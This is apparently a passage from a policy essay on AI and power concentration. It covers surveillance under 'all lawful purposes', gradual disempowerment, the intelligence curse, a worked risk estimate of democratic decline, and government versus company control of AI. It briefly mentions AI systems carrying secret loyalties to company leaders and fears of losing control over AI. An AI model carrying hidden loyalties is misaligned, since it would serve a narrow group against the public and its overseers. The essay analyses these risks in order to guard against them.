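But "all lawful purposes" may permit a great deal. For example, Amodei thinks the Constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation in public places. That was impractical when people had to listen to the recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. A government could therefore lawfully build a surveillance system that would be very useful to a future autocrat. Amodei wants new civil-liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to close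 such gaps.

The dispute also weakens one of the remedies that Davidson and colleagues considered most secure. They argued correctly that governments cannot change a supplier's terms on their own, and Anthropic kept its terms. But the government made keeping them very expensive, and other suppliers will have noticed. Courts remained a check, since one struck down a designation that the president had publicly supported. The appeal will largely determine whether they can protect a company that refuses the government's demands.

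### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a small group could gain control without breaking the law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines the United States after AI has taken over most jobs. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with AI systems that favour the companies that built them. The candidates compete over how much money to give people who no longer work, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide on investment and foreign policy.

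As in her earlier article on extreme power concentration, the underlying cause is automation, which would leave most people with no labour to withhold. Rich people would gain influence because money would buy labour much more easily than it does now. A billionaire today has to find, persuade and manage suitable people, but could run more copies of an AI system by paying for more computers.

Hadshar accepts that companies already influence politics and says she would not be very worried if AI stopped improving. Her concern depends on AI eventually replacing nearly all human work, and on a small group having much better systems than everyone else. If elections were still real, voters might tax that group or break up its companies, but she fears they would no longer understand what was happening well enough to do so, either because events moved too fast or because powerful people deliberately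 confused them.

Other writers reached similar conclusions in 2025, including Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Luke Drago called a related danger the "intelligence curse", after the oil curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to please taxpayers.

Norway remained a liberal democracy after oil made it rich, partly because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil. This suggests that a country might be less likely to remain democratic if it had weakened its courts, press and legislature before AI replaced its workers.

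### Whether a declining democracy should still lead

Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that if someone has to lead, the relevant comparison is with the likely alternative, and that a damaged democracy is still much freer than China. Americans voted out the ruling party's majorities in Congress in November 2026, an opportunity Chinese voters do not have.

Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose an autocracy that led in AI would have an 80% chance of using it to entrench itself, a competitive authoritarian regime 40%, and a liberal democracy 10%. If the leading democracy had a 30% chance of becoming competitive authoritarian, its overall risk would be:

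0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19

A 19% risk of entrenchment is still far lower than 80%. But racing only helps if it changes who leads. If it raised the democracy's chance of leading from 60% to 80%, it would reduce the risk of entrenchment by 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.19), or about 12 percentage points. The reduction would be 14 points if the democracy were certain to stay liberal. On these figures, democratic decline weakens the case for racing only slightly, and the loss of control over AI that Tegmark fears matters much more. Decline would matter more if it were more likely, or if competitive authoritarian governments were nearly as dangerous as full autocracies.

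Every kind of entrenchment also counts as equally bad in these numbers. Amodei would probably disagree, since he thinks China has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism. People outside the US and China might care less which government led, because they cannot vote in American elections either. Davidson and colleagues warn that whoever seized power in the leading country might then dominate the rest of the world.

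A second reply is that voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, whereas Americans can replace a president after four years. Davidson and colleagues consider company leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties, and Amodei admits that companies like his own are a danger. He thinks they are less dangerous than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and means of coercion. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it seems right for now, since a company that built an army would quickly attract attention.

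The choice between government and private control of AI may also matter less in a country whose democracy is failing. Orbán, for example, influenced much of the Hungarian press through loyal private owners. An American president who could reward friendly AI companies and blacklist others might gain similar influence without nationalising any of them.

Weakening the state could also make other AI risks worse. It may take a government to stop companies from cutting corners, protect their models from foreign spies, and respond if someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single national project might reduce dangerous competition and improve security. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier warn that AI could make governments despotic or leave them too weak to govern people and organisations with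 their own powerful AI.

A state can be strong without giving the president all its power. Davidson and colleagues want the executive and the legislature each to have their own technical experts, so that Congress could check what officials and companies told it. This would help against reckless companies as well as a lawless president. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes such oversight more likely, because congressional committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's signature. A new law limiting the government's use of AI would still need that signature, or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto.
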